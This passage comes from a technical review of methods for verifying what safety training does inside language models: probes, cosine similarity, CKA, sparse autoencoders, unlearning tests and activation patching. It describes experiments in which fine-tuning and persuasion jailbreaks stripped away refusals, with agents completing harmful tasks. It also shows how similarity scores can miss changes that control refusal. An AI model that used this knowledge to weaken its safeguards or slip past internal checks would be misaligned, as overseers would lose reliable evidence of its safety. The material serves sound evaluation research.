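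Word counts are also a weak baseline. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared four probes with two language models that classify text as safe or unsafe, giving every monitor both the prompt and the answer. The probes reached AUCs between 0.965 and 0.982, and the text models reached 0.995 and 0.996. The probes' main advantage was that they needed less computation. The better text model needed roughly 760,000 times as much extra computation as one of the probes, which could reuse activations that the answering model had already computed. For someone who only wants to know whether a text is harmful, a good text classifier is the more accurate choice.

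### Did safety training put the signal there?

Even a probe that detects more than words doesn't show where the model learned the distinction. The probe may have learned it instead of the model, since a probe with thousands of weights may fit almost any labels. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to guard against this. A control task gives the same examples labels unrelated to the property of interest. If a probe does nearly as well on those labels, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the model. Tsatsos borrowed the idea to judge the size of the rotation, but that comparison doesn't test whether the probes could have learned arbitrary labels.

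An even simpler control is to probe a model before it has learned anything about harm. In *harmfulness directions in olmo*, Maruyama and Pace probed 39 versions of Olmo 3 7B, from nearly untrained to the finished chat model. They used the difference-in-means direction for seven categories of harm, with ordinary instructions as the harmless prompts. The AUC was already above 0.9 in the earliest versions, including one close to its random starting weights. Even a random network gives different words different activations, so a linear probe can separate harmful from harmless prompts if they use different vocabularies.

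The researchers then had a language model paraphrase the test prompts. In the early versions, AUC dropped to between about 0.6 and 0.8. It rose unevenly during pretraining and was high again in the post-trained versions. This suggests that the model eventually learned something about harm that doesn't depend on particular words. But in a further test on outside data, changing the sentence structure of only the harmless prompts raised the early scores again. A checker therefore has to match the two groups in structure as well as vocabulary. Maruyama and Pace present the work as exploratory, and it covers one family of models.

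The pretrained model is the most direct control for safety training. In Tsatsos's experiment, probes on the four pretrained models scored 0.878 to 0.931 at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. New probes on the corresponding chat models scored only 0.016 to 0.052 higher. Post-training appears to have added at most that much on this measure, and it includes much more than safety training. In these models, most of the ability to make this distinction therefore came from pretraining.

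Maruyama and Pace found a larger change when they used the directions to steer the chat model. Directions from late in pretraining had a modest effect on its refusals, while those from the post-training versions worked much better. The directions also shifted markedly when supervised fine-tuning began. So post-training may do more to connect a representation of harm to refusal than to create that representation. This would fit Labunets' finding that the refusal direction gained influence between training stages.

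### Recognising harm without refusing it

If recognition and refusal are separate, a checker should be able to find cases where a model does one without the other. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for such cases in Qwen and Llama chat models at two token positions: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that close the user's turn. They chose these positions because removing the markers made the models refuse much less often, which suggested that refusal forms while the model processes them.

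Zhao and colleagues then examined the prompts that the models handled wrongly. Harmful requests that a model accepted tended to lie close to other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but closer to accepted requests at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that a model refused tended to lie close to other harmless requests at the first position, but closer to refused requests at the second. A probe for harmfulness could therefore classify these requests correctly at the end of the instruction but mostly predict the model's behaviour at the end of the prompt.

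These patterns are only correlations, so the researchers also steered the models. Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made the models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two directions apart, the researchers added a question to each request about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

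The first half of this result is more convincing than the second. "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so a model pushed towards refusing might say "No" regardless of what it represented about harm. When a reader raised a similar point online, the researchers replied that the refusal direction mostly seems to trigger words of refusal and may not reflect a deeper decision to decline. The experiment shows that the two directions have different effects, but it is weaker evidence that steering towards refusal leaves the model's assessment of harm intact.

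Later studies have found a similar separation in other models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of only 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model. Refusal followed the harm signal in two of the study's four models, with causal evidence for only one. In a third, refusal followed moral content more broadly, and the results for the fourth were unclear.

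*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a weak harm signal in a multilingual model that peaked in the middle, at layer 9. The change that accompanied refusal was almost at right angles to this signal, and its length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. The effect of adding the harm direction at layer 10 faded before the output, so steering along a harm direction evidently doesn't cause refusals in every model.

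### What survives when refusals weaken

The separation matters in practice when someone trains a model further. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained three open chat models to operate websites, using only harmless tasks. They then gave the agents harmful tasks, such as buying illegal drugs, on mock websites. The Llama agent's refusal rate fell from 32% to 8%, and the share of harmful tasks it completed rose from 24% to 62%. The other two models had refused only 3% of the tasks before training and refused slightly more afterwards, but they also became much better at completing harmful tasks.

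The team applied a harmfulness probe to the agents' activations. On harmful tasks, the probe's average score over the whole input was between 3.45 and 6.14 for the three agents, but its score at the final token, where the answer begins, was between −4.87 and −8.18. When they started the agents' answers with a sentence about refusing harmful requests, the final-token scores turned positive and the agents refused more often.

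This looks much like the pattern that Zhao and colleagues found, in which harm is still detectable in the instruction but not at the point where the answer is determined. But the averages may be weaker evidence than they seem, because Hahm and colleagues trained the probe to separate openly harmful requests from ordinary instructions and made no text-only comparison. The highest scores fell on phrases such as "hacking tools", so the probe may have been responding to the words themselves. Adding the probe's direction to the Llama agent's activations raised its refusal rate on harmful tasks to 96%, but also made it refuse 98% of harmless ones.

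Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence that the signal survives. They fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that this barely changed their internal signal of harmfulness. They used that signal to build a detector, Latent Guard, which caught 75% of requests that relied on persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text, caught 17.8%. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* similarly reports that probes identified harmful prompts with up to 99% accuracy, and that the signal persisted when the models complied.

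A third experiment tested something different, whether a probe on one model can protect another. Guan and colleagues gave a model with 14 billion parameters preference training for safety, then fine-tuned it on 20,000 harmless examples. The average success rate of two jailbreaks rose from 5.8% to 50%. They then ran the finished conversations through a separate, unmodified model with 32 billion parameters and applied a probe to its activations. Blocking every answer the probe flagged reduced the jailbreak success rate to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 10.8% to 12.4%. The probe therefore protected the weakened model, but the experiment doesn't show what that model still represented, because the probe didn't read its activations.

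Some developers may try to close the gap through training. *HARC* (2026) fine-tunes a model to couple its harmfulness and refusal directions, which makes it harder for a jailbreak to suppress refusal alone. A more immediate remedy for a checker is to train a probe on prompts labelled by whether the model refused them, using activations from the end of the prompt. This refusal probe can detect damage that a harmfulness probe misses, as in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*. It comes closer to measuring what safety training is supposed to change, but its labels come from a behavioural test and have the same gaps as that test. It is also a static check, which a fragile model can pass, as Jiang and colleagues showed.

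## What do before-and-after similarity scores show?

A probe tracks one chosen property through training and can miss any other change. Similarity scores compare whole activations from before and after training, so no property has to be chosen. The result is usually close to 1, but both of the common scores can stay high even when the activations change in a way that determines whether the model refuses.

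### What cosine similarity ignores

Let a be a prompt's activation before training and a′ its activation afterwards, at the same layer and token. Their cosine similarity is

cos(a, a′) = (a · a′) / (‖a‖ ‖a′‖),

where a · a′ multiplies matching numbers and adds up the products, and ‖a‖ is the length of the vector. Dividing by the lengths makes the score blind to any change in length. If training doubled every number in the activation, the cosine would still be 1.

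The score also responds weakly to small sideways movements. Suppose training adds a vector at right angles to a, and that this vector is r times as long as a. Then

cos(a, a′) = 1 / √(1 + r²).

A shift of 6% of an activation's length leaves the cosine similarity at about 0.998, and a shift of 20% leaves it at about 0.98. Whether such a shift matters depends on its direction. For example, a model might refuse whenever an activation of length 100 lies more than 5 units along one particular direction. A shift of 6 units along that direction can then turn an answer into a refusal. Shifts of about this relative size can change the behaviour of real models.

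Cosines between raw activations also tend to be high for a reason unrelated to training. Tsatsos points out that a few coordinates with very large values dominate them. Suppose every activation consists of a part of length 10 that is the same for all prompts and a part of length 2 that depends on the prompt. If training replaced the second part with something unrelated of the same length, the cosine would still be 100/104, or 0.96. When Tsatsos compared safety directions, the raw cosines ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across test groups in one model family. He found them too unstable to interpret, so he rescaled each coordinate before comparing the directions.

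### What CKA ignores

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA as a way to compare whole sets of activations from different neural networks. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes it as one of the most widely used measures for this purpose. Let X be a table of activations before training, with one row per prompt and one column per number in the activation, and let Y be the same table after training. The checker first subtracts each column's average from that column. Linear CKA, the usual version, is then

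CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Put another way, it is the cosine between the two models' tables of prompt similarity, whose entries are the products a · b for each pair of prompts.

The two scores ignore different changes.

| Change to the activations | Cosine | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| All grow by the same factor | Ignores it | Ignores it |
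| All gain the same added vector | Generally falls | Ignores it |
| The whole set rotates | Generally falls | Ignores it |
| Some directions stretch more than others | Generally falls | Generally falls |

Kornblith and colleagues wanted a similarity score that ignores rotation because networks trained from different random starting points have no common axes. They didn't want it to ignore every reversible linear transformation, because they proved that such a score would be the same for any two sets of activations (barring degenerate ones) once each activation contained at least as many numbers as there were prompts. Such a score would be useless with the 450 prompts of XSTest and activations of 4,096 numbers. Unlike networks trained from different starting points, a safety-tuned model inherits its axes from the pretrained model, so a rotation between the two is information about what training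 did, which CKA discards.

Linear CKA does not detect a constant vector added to every activation, because it subtracts the average activation before comparing models. Such a vector can still change behaviour. Arditi and colleagues made chat models refuse harmless requests by adding the refusal direction to their activations. At the layer where the vector is added, linear CKA between the steered and unsteered model is exactly 1. The same problem can arise unintentionally when a checker compares only harmful prompts. If training shifted the activations for all of those prompts by the same vector, towards refusal, CKA would not detect the change. Using a mix of harmful and harmless prompts avoids this problem.

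CKA can also fall when behaviour stays the same. As in Lee and Kondor's proof, two models with identical outputs can have internal representations that differ by a reversible linear transformation. Such a transformation can stretch some directions more than others, which lowers CKA.

### Small differences that matter

CKA gives most weight to the directions in which prompts vary most. Suppose a set of prompts varies in two independent ways, by topic with a variance of 10 and by harmfulness with a variance of 1. If training erased the harmfulness difference completely, CKA would be

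10² / (√(10² + 1²) × 10) = 0.995.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, showed the problem in BERT, an older language model. They removed directions from its last-layer activations, starting with those that varied least, and measured how well a probe could still classify the sentiment of sentences. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random starts. CKA did not show a detectable change until they had removed 97% of the directions. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

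This threshold is too lenient for a before-and-after comparison, because a fine-tuned model normally stays much closer to its original than two separately trained networks are to each other. A checker could set a lower threshold, but the measure would still give more weight to large directions and could still miss a small direction that controls refusal.

More sensitive measures exist, but they have drawbacks. The orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap, detected the damage when about 85% of directions had been removed and accuracy was 70%. A third measure, projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis, detected it at about 55%, when accuracy was still 75%. But by that measure, the seventh layers of two BERT copies were also further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer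 in the same copy, so it would raise many false alarms. Ding and colleagues also tested whether any of the measures could predict accuracy on unfamiliar data, and on one set of models none did significantly better than chance. This is discouraging for safety work, because the failures of most concern occur on unfamiliar prompts.

Similarity scores can also be unstable when they are calculated from too few prompts. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA needed about 10,000 images to give stable results when comparing image models. Comparing a model with its own fine-tuned copy may need fewer examples, but a checker who uses a hundred prompts should at least repeat the calculation on different samples.

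### How far each kind of training moves activations

In Tsatsos's preliminary run, on the same four pretrained models as his main experiment, the gap between training methods is larger than is apparent from the cosines. After reinforcement learning, the cosines were at least 0.9998, which the formula above converts to sideways shifts of at most 2%. After distillation, they were 0.79 to 0.96, which converts to shifts of 29% to 78%. Tsatsos also measured the distances directly in the reinforcement-learning models and found them to be 0.6% to 1.8% of the activation's length.

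The other measurements also showed little change. Moving a frozen probe to the reinforcement-learning versions changed its AUC by at most 0.002, and the safety direction kept a cosine of at least 0.999 with the original. Mukherjee and colleagues, whom Tsatsos cites, found that reinforcement learning updated only about 5% to 30% of a model's parameters, which may help explain these results.

He is cautious about the result because he recorded the run less fully than his main experiment, he did not note which version of one of the four models he used, and the other three all came from a single project. He says they show nothing about reinforcement learning in general.

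The ranking is also a poor guide to safety. Activations moved furthest in the distilled models, which were trained to reason. Reinforcement learning may typically move activations very little, but it can still weaken refusals, as it did in Lu and colleagues' experiment with simple arithmetic. A fixed threshold such as "cosine below 0.98 means that safety training took effect" would mostly sort models by training method.

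### Similar activations, different features

Sparse autoencoders can show small movements in more detail. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra used them on Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers. He fine-tuned a separate copy on each of four tasks, using 2,000 examples each for three tasks and 50 for the fourth, tool calling. The safety examples taught refusal and came from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests. He compared each copy with the starting model on up to 100 held-out examples per task, calculating cosine similarity for both the raw activations and the lists of active features.

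| Training task | Layer 7, raw | Layer 7, features | Layer 22, raw | Layer 22, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Arithmetic reasoning | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

At layer 22, the cosine between raw activations before and after safety training was 0.980, which looks like almost no change, while the cosine between feature lists was 0.707. The two scores can differ this much because a sparse autoencoder sets every feature below a threshold to zero, so a small shift can switch features on or off. If training replaces 15 of 50 active features with 15 others, all equally strong, the cosine between feature lists drops to 35/50, or 0.70. The autoencoder also subtracts a fixed offset before it computes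 features, which may remove some of what keeps raw cosines high.

The result is weak evidence about safety training in particular, because arithmetic training produced the same feature drift at layer 22 and the sentence-comparison task produced considerably more. The starting model was also already instruction-tuned, so the experiment measures the effect of extra refusal training on a finished chat model. The first safety tuning of a pretrained model may have quite different effects.

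Chopra argues that safety training is still distinctive because it disrupts more features early in the network than late. He counts 30 switched features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, and no other task switched more features at layer 7 than at layer 22. But these totals largely result from his counting method. He picked out three unusual directions of change at layer 7 and one at layer 22, then listed the ten features that each direction switched most often. The cosines in the table, however, suggest more drift at layer 22 than at layer 7. A language model that sorted the switched features by topic classed only 2 of the 30 early ones and none of the 10 late ones as related to safety.

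The dictionary, the set of features that the autoencoder can detect, poses a further problem. Google fitted it to the starting model, and Chopra kept it fixed so that any difference would come from the fine-tuned model. This makes the comparison consistent, but a feature may not stand for the same thing in both models. If the dictionary describes the fine-tuned model's activations badly, some of the drift comes from that poor fit.

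A dictionary fitted to a model before fine-tuning does not always fit the model afterwards. According to Tsatsos's summary of work by Kissane and colleagues, a dictionary fitted to the pretrained Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance, almost as much as the 99.01% for a dictionary fitted to the chat model itself. For the first Gemma 2B, however, the pretrained model's dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. Anyone who reports feature drift should therefore also report how accurately the dictionary reconstructs the new model's activations. Minder and colleagues offer another option, a "crosscoder", which learns one dictionary from both models and can identify features new to the chat model.

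### Unlearning as a test case

Nobody knows what activations a model should have after ideal safety training, so there is no target to compare them with. Machine unlearning trains a finished model to remove the influence of chosen data, and its target, at least in principle, is a model that never saw that data. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou, 2026) defines this target as a model retrained from the same starting point and with the same procedure as the original, but only on the data not chosen for removal. The paper's two main scores compare the outputs of the unlearned and retrained models.

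In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) also compared activations. They applied a range of unlearning methods to image classifiers that recognise 1,000 kinds of object, to remove 100 of them. Several methods brought accuracy close to that of a model retrained without those 100, but every unlearned model was more similar to the original than to the retrained one, as measured by CKA.

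Some of the models that did well on accuracy had barely changed internally. Their activations closely resembled those of models in which the researchers had applied unlearning only to the final layer, which turns internal features into answers. Other methods produced models that resembled neither the original nor the retrained one, and a visualisation showed that their features had collapsed. In those cases, low similarity to the original would have suggested that unlearning had worked, so the comparison with the retrained model was needed to reveal the damage.

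The finding is slightly weaker evidence against unlearning than it seems, because an unlearned model starts from the original's weights, while the retrained model starts from scratch. That alone should make the unlearned model more like the original. A second model retrained from a different random start would be a useful control, to show how similar two models are when neither has seen the data being unlearned.

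Retraining a large language model usually takes too much compute. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, used a less demanding test: after unlearning, they briefly trained the model again and checked whether the lost performance came back. They tried to make Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, forget one set of paper abstracts and computer code. The simplest method lowered its accuracy on those texts from 78.9% to between 58.2% and 65.4%, while CKA similarity stayed close to 1 at every layer. One round of training on the same texts restored most of the lost accuracy, bringing it back to about 77% for two of the six methods.

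They then made 100 requests in a row at three learning rates. They also measured how far the average activation moved along the two directions in which the original model's activations varied most. Unlike CKA, this distance can reflect a constant shift.

| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | Distance after unlearning | Distance after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
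| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | under 0.1% | 2.1% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

All three models would have appeared to have forgotten most of the material on a behavioural test. The internal distance distinguished the two that could recover from the one that could not, before any relearning. CKA followed the same pattern, remaining low only in the model that could not recover. This is the best evidence in this literature that a similarity measure can add information to a behavioural test.

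However, the third model's permanent loss extended to the texts it was supposed to retain. Its accuracy on them dropped to zero and recovered to only 1.8%. Its very low similarity score indicated general damage rather than successful forgetting.

The distances can't be compared between models either. In further tests by Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-14B still had an accuracy of 75.2% at a distance of 25.9, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct had fallen to 0.1% at a distance of 1.8. Within the Llama model, a smaller distance did not always mean better recovery. Its accuracy recovered to 73.2% after the unlearning method that gave the distance of 1.8, but only to 43.6% after another method that gave a distance of 1.3.

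In a related experiment, retraining Yi-6B recovered far more of its accuracy on the forgotten texts than changing the prompts did. Accuracy stayed at or below 0.03% when the researchers paraphrased the prompts, added a jailbreak or supplied five examples from the forgotten material. It returned to 78.2% after training on the full set of forgotten texts, and to 65.7% after training on an equal amount of unrelated text. The model could hardly have learned the forgotten material directly from the unrelated text, but it had also lost general ability, so part of that recovery may have nothing to do with the forgotten material.

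Xu and colleagues had no retrained model to compare with, so the high CKA scores alone do not show that the knowledge survived. A model that had never seen a few abstracts might also be nearly identical to the original. The evidence that the knowledge survived comes from the relearning. The researchers conclude that no single measure can reliably certify lasting unlearning, and they recommend combining behavioural tests, limited relearning and internal comparisons.

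The closest case to safety fine-tuning comes from models that accept both text and images. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained three such models to give a fixed refusal instead of harmful answers, while keeping their behaviour on harmless prompts stable. Text-only training cut the success rate of harmful image prompts against one of them, LLaVA-1.5, from 86% to 1%, but the CKA similarity between its representations of images before and after training was still 0.95.

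Balaji and colleagues suggest that text and images share a decision boundary near LLaVA's output, and that training moved this boundary while leaving the internal representations largely unchanged. They did not test this by intervening on the model, and they calculated CKA from only 100 examples of each type of input. The LLaVA result was also the exception among their six combinations of model and training direction. In the other five, lower CKA went with a larger effect on the type of input that the training had not covered.

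A low score did not guarantee robustness in these models. The researchers wrote harmful requests as text inside images, and the models often failed to refuse them. An automated safety classifier judged unsafe 16.3% of LLaVA's answers and 19.2% of those from InstructBLIP, the model whose CKA fell earliest and furthest. The classifier missed about half of the unsafe answers that human judges identified, so the true rates were probably higher.

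### What a high or a low score supports

A high score indicates only that training preserved the activation features that the score weights most, on the prompts tested and at the layer measured. It suggests, for example, that a probe or dictionary fitted to the old model may be worth trying on the new one, although the checker still has to test it there. A high score does not show that behaviour stayed the same or that safety training failed. LLaVA's refusals changed almost completely even though its CKA score was 0.95.

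A low score is evidence that something substantial changed, if the checker used enough prompts and ruled out harmless changes of coordinates. It does not show what changed or whether the change was an improvement. The same low score could come from distillation, arithmetic training or a model that has stopped working.

Similarity scores are more informative with controls. Besides comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, evaluators can compare safety training with an equal amount of training on a neutral task, such as arithmetic. If the neutral training moves the activations just as far, the size of the movement is not evidence about safety. These limits apply to scores that compare whole activations. A tamper test might instead compare only a safety-related direction, which is a different measurement.

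The score itself also needs testing before anyone sets a pass mark. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, describes two ways to do this. One is to check whether differences in the score correspond to differences in the models' outputs. The other is to build groups of models known to differ and check whether the score distinguishes them. For safety training, the groups could consist of models that refuse equally often at first but lose different amounts of refusal under further training, like the copies Lu and colleagues built.

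## Can activation patching show that the change causes the safe behaviour?

Activation patching is a more direct test of whether the change makes a model refuse, which probes and similarity scores cannot show. It copies some of the activations from one run into another. The results are easy to overinterpret, and researchers still disagree about what some of them mean.

### Scoring a patch

To compare the two XSTest questions about killing a person and killing a Python process, the checker first needs a number for the behaviour. A common choice is the model's score for a first word that begins a refusal, such as "Sorry", minus its score for one that begins an answer, such as "Sure". For example, the result might be 4 on the question about a person (the clean run), which the model refuses, and −6 on the question about a Python process (the corrupted run), which it answers. Copying the activation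 at one layer and token from the clean run into the corrupted run might then raise the second score to 1.5.

The normalised effect is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.5 + 6) / (4 + 6) = 0.75.

An effect of 0 means that copying the activation changed nothing, and 1 means that it carried over the whole difference between the runs. The checker repeats this for other layers and averages the effect over many pairs of prompts.

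Patching can have a sizeable effect on the score without changing what the model does. For example, if the patched score were −1, the effect would be 0.5, but the model would still explain how to stop the program.

### Sufficient is not necessary

Copying an activation from the refusing run into the answering run tests whether it is sufficient to produce a refusal. Patching in the other direction tests whether that activation is necessary for the refusal. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that neither result implies the other.

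Suppose a model refuses if either of two components detects harm. Copying either component's activation from the refusing run into the answering run produces a refusal, so each is sufficient. Disabling just one in the refusing run changes nothing because the other still works, so neither is necessary. If the model instead refuses only when both components detect harm, copying one activation doesn't produce a refusal, but disabling one component prevents it. A checker who ran only one of the two tests would therefore miss both components in one of these cases.

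Sufficiency also doesn't show which layers performed the decisive computation. A late layer's activation contains the results of all the layers before it, so copying it can produce a refusal even if that computation happened much earlier.

### Patching between two versions of a model

Patching activations between two prompts shows how a finished model distinguishes them. Copying activations between two versions of a model on the same prompt tests what training contributed, because any difference between the runs comes from the training between the versions.

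*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method as cross-model activation patching. The task was unrelated to safety: the model read which objects were in seven boxes and had to name the contents of one. LLaMA-7B was right 66% of the time, and two copies fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82% of the time. The researchers identified 72 attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that the original model used for this task. Some of these heads fetch the object's name. When the researchers copied the outputs of those heads in a tuned model into the original, the original's accuracy rose to the tuned model's level. They concluded that fine-tuning had improved an existing mechanism.

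The closest safety experiment is by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*. They trained three pretrained models to follow instructions, then gave each one preference training for safety. The safety training only rescaled the outputs of individual neurons, so each neuron kept its meaning. They ranked neurons by how much this training changed their activations. They then copied the activations of the top 20,000 neurons, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total, from the safety-tuned model into an earlier version at every token of the answer.

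Chen and colleagues report that activation patching recovered over 90% of the safety performance, as scored by a separate model that rates harm. On their main test set, recovery by the normalised formula was 102% for Llama 2, 97% for Mistral and 81% for Gemma when the activations went into the version just before safety training, and 63% to 67% when they went into the pretrained model. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, recovery was 71% to 82% for the version just before safety training.

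Copying the activations of enough neurons will always restore the behaviour, as Chen and colleagues point out. The result is informative only because the set was small and copying an equal number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. This is good evidence that the changed activations are sufficient for much of the safer behaviour. However, the training method could only rescale neurons, which made the change unusually easy to copy. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, and its effects may be harder to isolate in a small set of neurons.

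A failed cross-model patch is harder to interpret. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* describes patching between versions of a model on simple facts, such as which country a city is in. Copying activations from the pretrained model into the tuned one almost always worked, but the reverse often failed, apparently because tuning had created new representations that the pretrained model couldn't use. Testing whether safety training is sufficient requires copying from the tuned model into the pretrained one. If the pretrained model still complies with a harmful request, the copied activation may play no part in refusal, or the pretrained model may be unable to use it.

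One way to avoid patching incompatible activations between versions is to run the same patching experiment separately in each version and compare the effects. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) does this for the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion. In the early layers, the ten attention heads with the strongest effects in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, against 0.051 for the same heads in the pretrained model. Training had amplified a mechanism that already existed. However, this method shows only that the mechanism grew stronger, which is less direct evidence than transferring the behaviour between versions.

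### Why the last layer always looks important

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used cross-model patching to study how refusals disappear. They gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training until it complied with none of the harmful requests in their test. After they fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples, it complied with 59.6%. Copying the final-layer activation from the safe version into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the refusal score at the first word of the answer. Copying in the other direction made the safe version favour compliance. The researchers concluded that the final layer's computation was the main cause.

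Patching the complete activation after the last layer doesn't show where the damage occurred. After that layer, a model only normalises the activation and converts it into scores for the next word. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, within a single model, copying the complete activation at this point transfers exactly 100% of the difference between two runs. Between two closely related models, the figure should be close to 100% wherever the damage occurred, so a fault in the fifth layer could produce the same result.

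Other evidence from Guo and colleagues better supports the view that the damaged model still represented harm. When they started its answers with a fixed refusal phrase, compliance fell from 59.6% to 2.1% without any retraining. This shows that the model could continue a refusal, but it doesn't show where the damage is.

### Different training, different mechanisms

A checker could use the same patching test everywhere if every training method produced refusals in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues compared three methods on three pretrained models: supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning about whether a request is safe, and ORPO, a form of preference training. In each tuned model, they copied activations from the harmless run into the harmful one to test whether those activations were necessary for refusal. Because they patched within each model, the results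 show how the finished models refuse but not that the training change causes the refusals.

In the table, a positive effect means the component supports refusal, and a negative effect means it suppresses refusal. The last column shows how stable the ranking of components was when the researchers resampled the prompts. A value of 1 means the ranking was identical every time.

| Model | Training | Harmful answers to disguised requests | Harmless prompts refused | Top-ranked component | Stability |
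|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | 47.8% | 59.6% | Attention head, layer 30 (−0.33) | 0.75 |
| | With reasoning | 45.3% | 42.8% | Feed-forward block, layer 31 (+0.90) | 0.81 |
| | Preference | 21.8% | 34.4% | Feed-forward block, layer 29 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Supervised | 44.2% | 36.0% | Feed-forward block, layer 40 | 0.45 |
| | With reasoning | 38.6% | 0.8% | Feed-forward block, layer 39 (−0.44) | 0.93 |
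| | Preference | 3.4% | 31.6% | Feed-forward block, layer 38 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | Supervised | 35.3% | 62.4% | Feed-forward block, layer 32 | 0.79 |
| | With reasoning | 36.6% | 24.0% | Feed-forward block, layer 31 (−0.36) | 0.90 |
| | Preference | 18.8% | 32.0% | Feed-forward block, layer 32 (+0.48) | 0.87 |

For whole layers, the effect peaked late in all nine tuned models. This is partly expected, for the same reason as Guo and colleagues' result. The results for individual components are more informative. In the supervised and preference-trained versions of Gemma, the effects were similar across the components tested, from 0.24 to 0.47, so the ranking of components depended heavily on which prompts the researchers used. The reasoning version relied on a few components with opposite effects, and its ranking was very stable.

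Each method also produced a refusal direction that differed from the pretrained model's and from those of the other methods. In all three models, the directions from supervised and preference training were more like each other than like the one from reasoning. In Gemma's late layers, for example, the cosine similarity between those two fell from 0.8 to 0.72. The choice of prompts probably does not explain these differences, because resampling the prompts gave directions with cosine similarities above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of the tuned Qwen models, where they were 0.7 to 0.8.

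Some of the differences between the preference version and the two supervised versions may come from their training data. Both supervised versions were trained on 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while the preference version was trained on 11,179 prompts built from the safety collection. Every run also used the same random seed, so we don't know how much two runs of the same method would differ with different seeds.

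There is at best suggestive evidence that robustness depends on which components carry refusal. Supervised Llama gave harmful answers to 65% of requests disguised as role play, while the preference-trained version blocked nearly all attacks. Qwen was more robust to role play, but even its preference-trained version gave harmful answers to 18.3% of requests with the vowels removed. Nguyen and colleagues link these weaknesses to the components that carry refusal, and suggest that attention heads are more sensitive to wording. But they had only 60 prompts per type of attack and didn't test the link by intervening. Pretrained Qwen was already weak against encoded requests, so its refusal mechanism may not be the cause.

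In the reasoning version of Gemma, steering towards refusal at the layers where the refusal direction was relatively strongest cut harmful answers from 36.0% to 17.2%. Steering at the layers with the largest patching effects cut them only from 38.0% to 32.8%. So patching can show where a refusal passes through the model without showing the best place to strengthen it. Strong steering barely affected Gemma's score on a knowledge test, but steering supervised Qwen where the direction was strongest cut its score from 59.0% to 30.0%.

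A single patching template therefore seems unlikely to suit every training method. Testing a few attention heads might reveal something in supervised Llama but would miss most of the mechanism in Qwen. Removing one component at a time could reveal little in a model with redundant components. The choice of output also matters, because models trained to reason may write out their reasoning before they answer, in which case their first word is neither a refusal nor a compliance. Nguyen and colleagues had to remove that reasoning to classify the answers. A checker can adapt the test to each model but should fix the rules for doing so beforehand, because otherwise it's easy to keep searching until some component gives the desired result.

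### Pathways that the model does not use

Patching a whole activation copies everything in it. Researchers who want to isolate one property often patch a single direction v instead, leaving the rest of the activation alone:

new activation = old activation + (p_clean − p_corrupted) v,

where p is the activation's position along v in each run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

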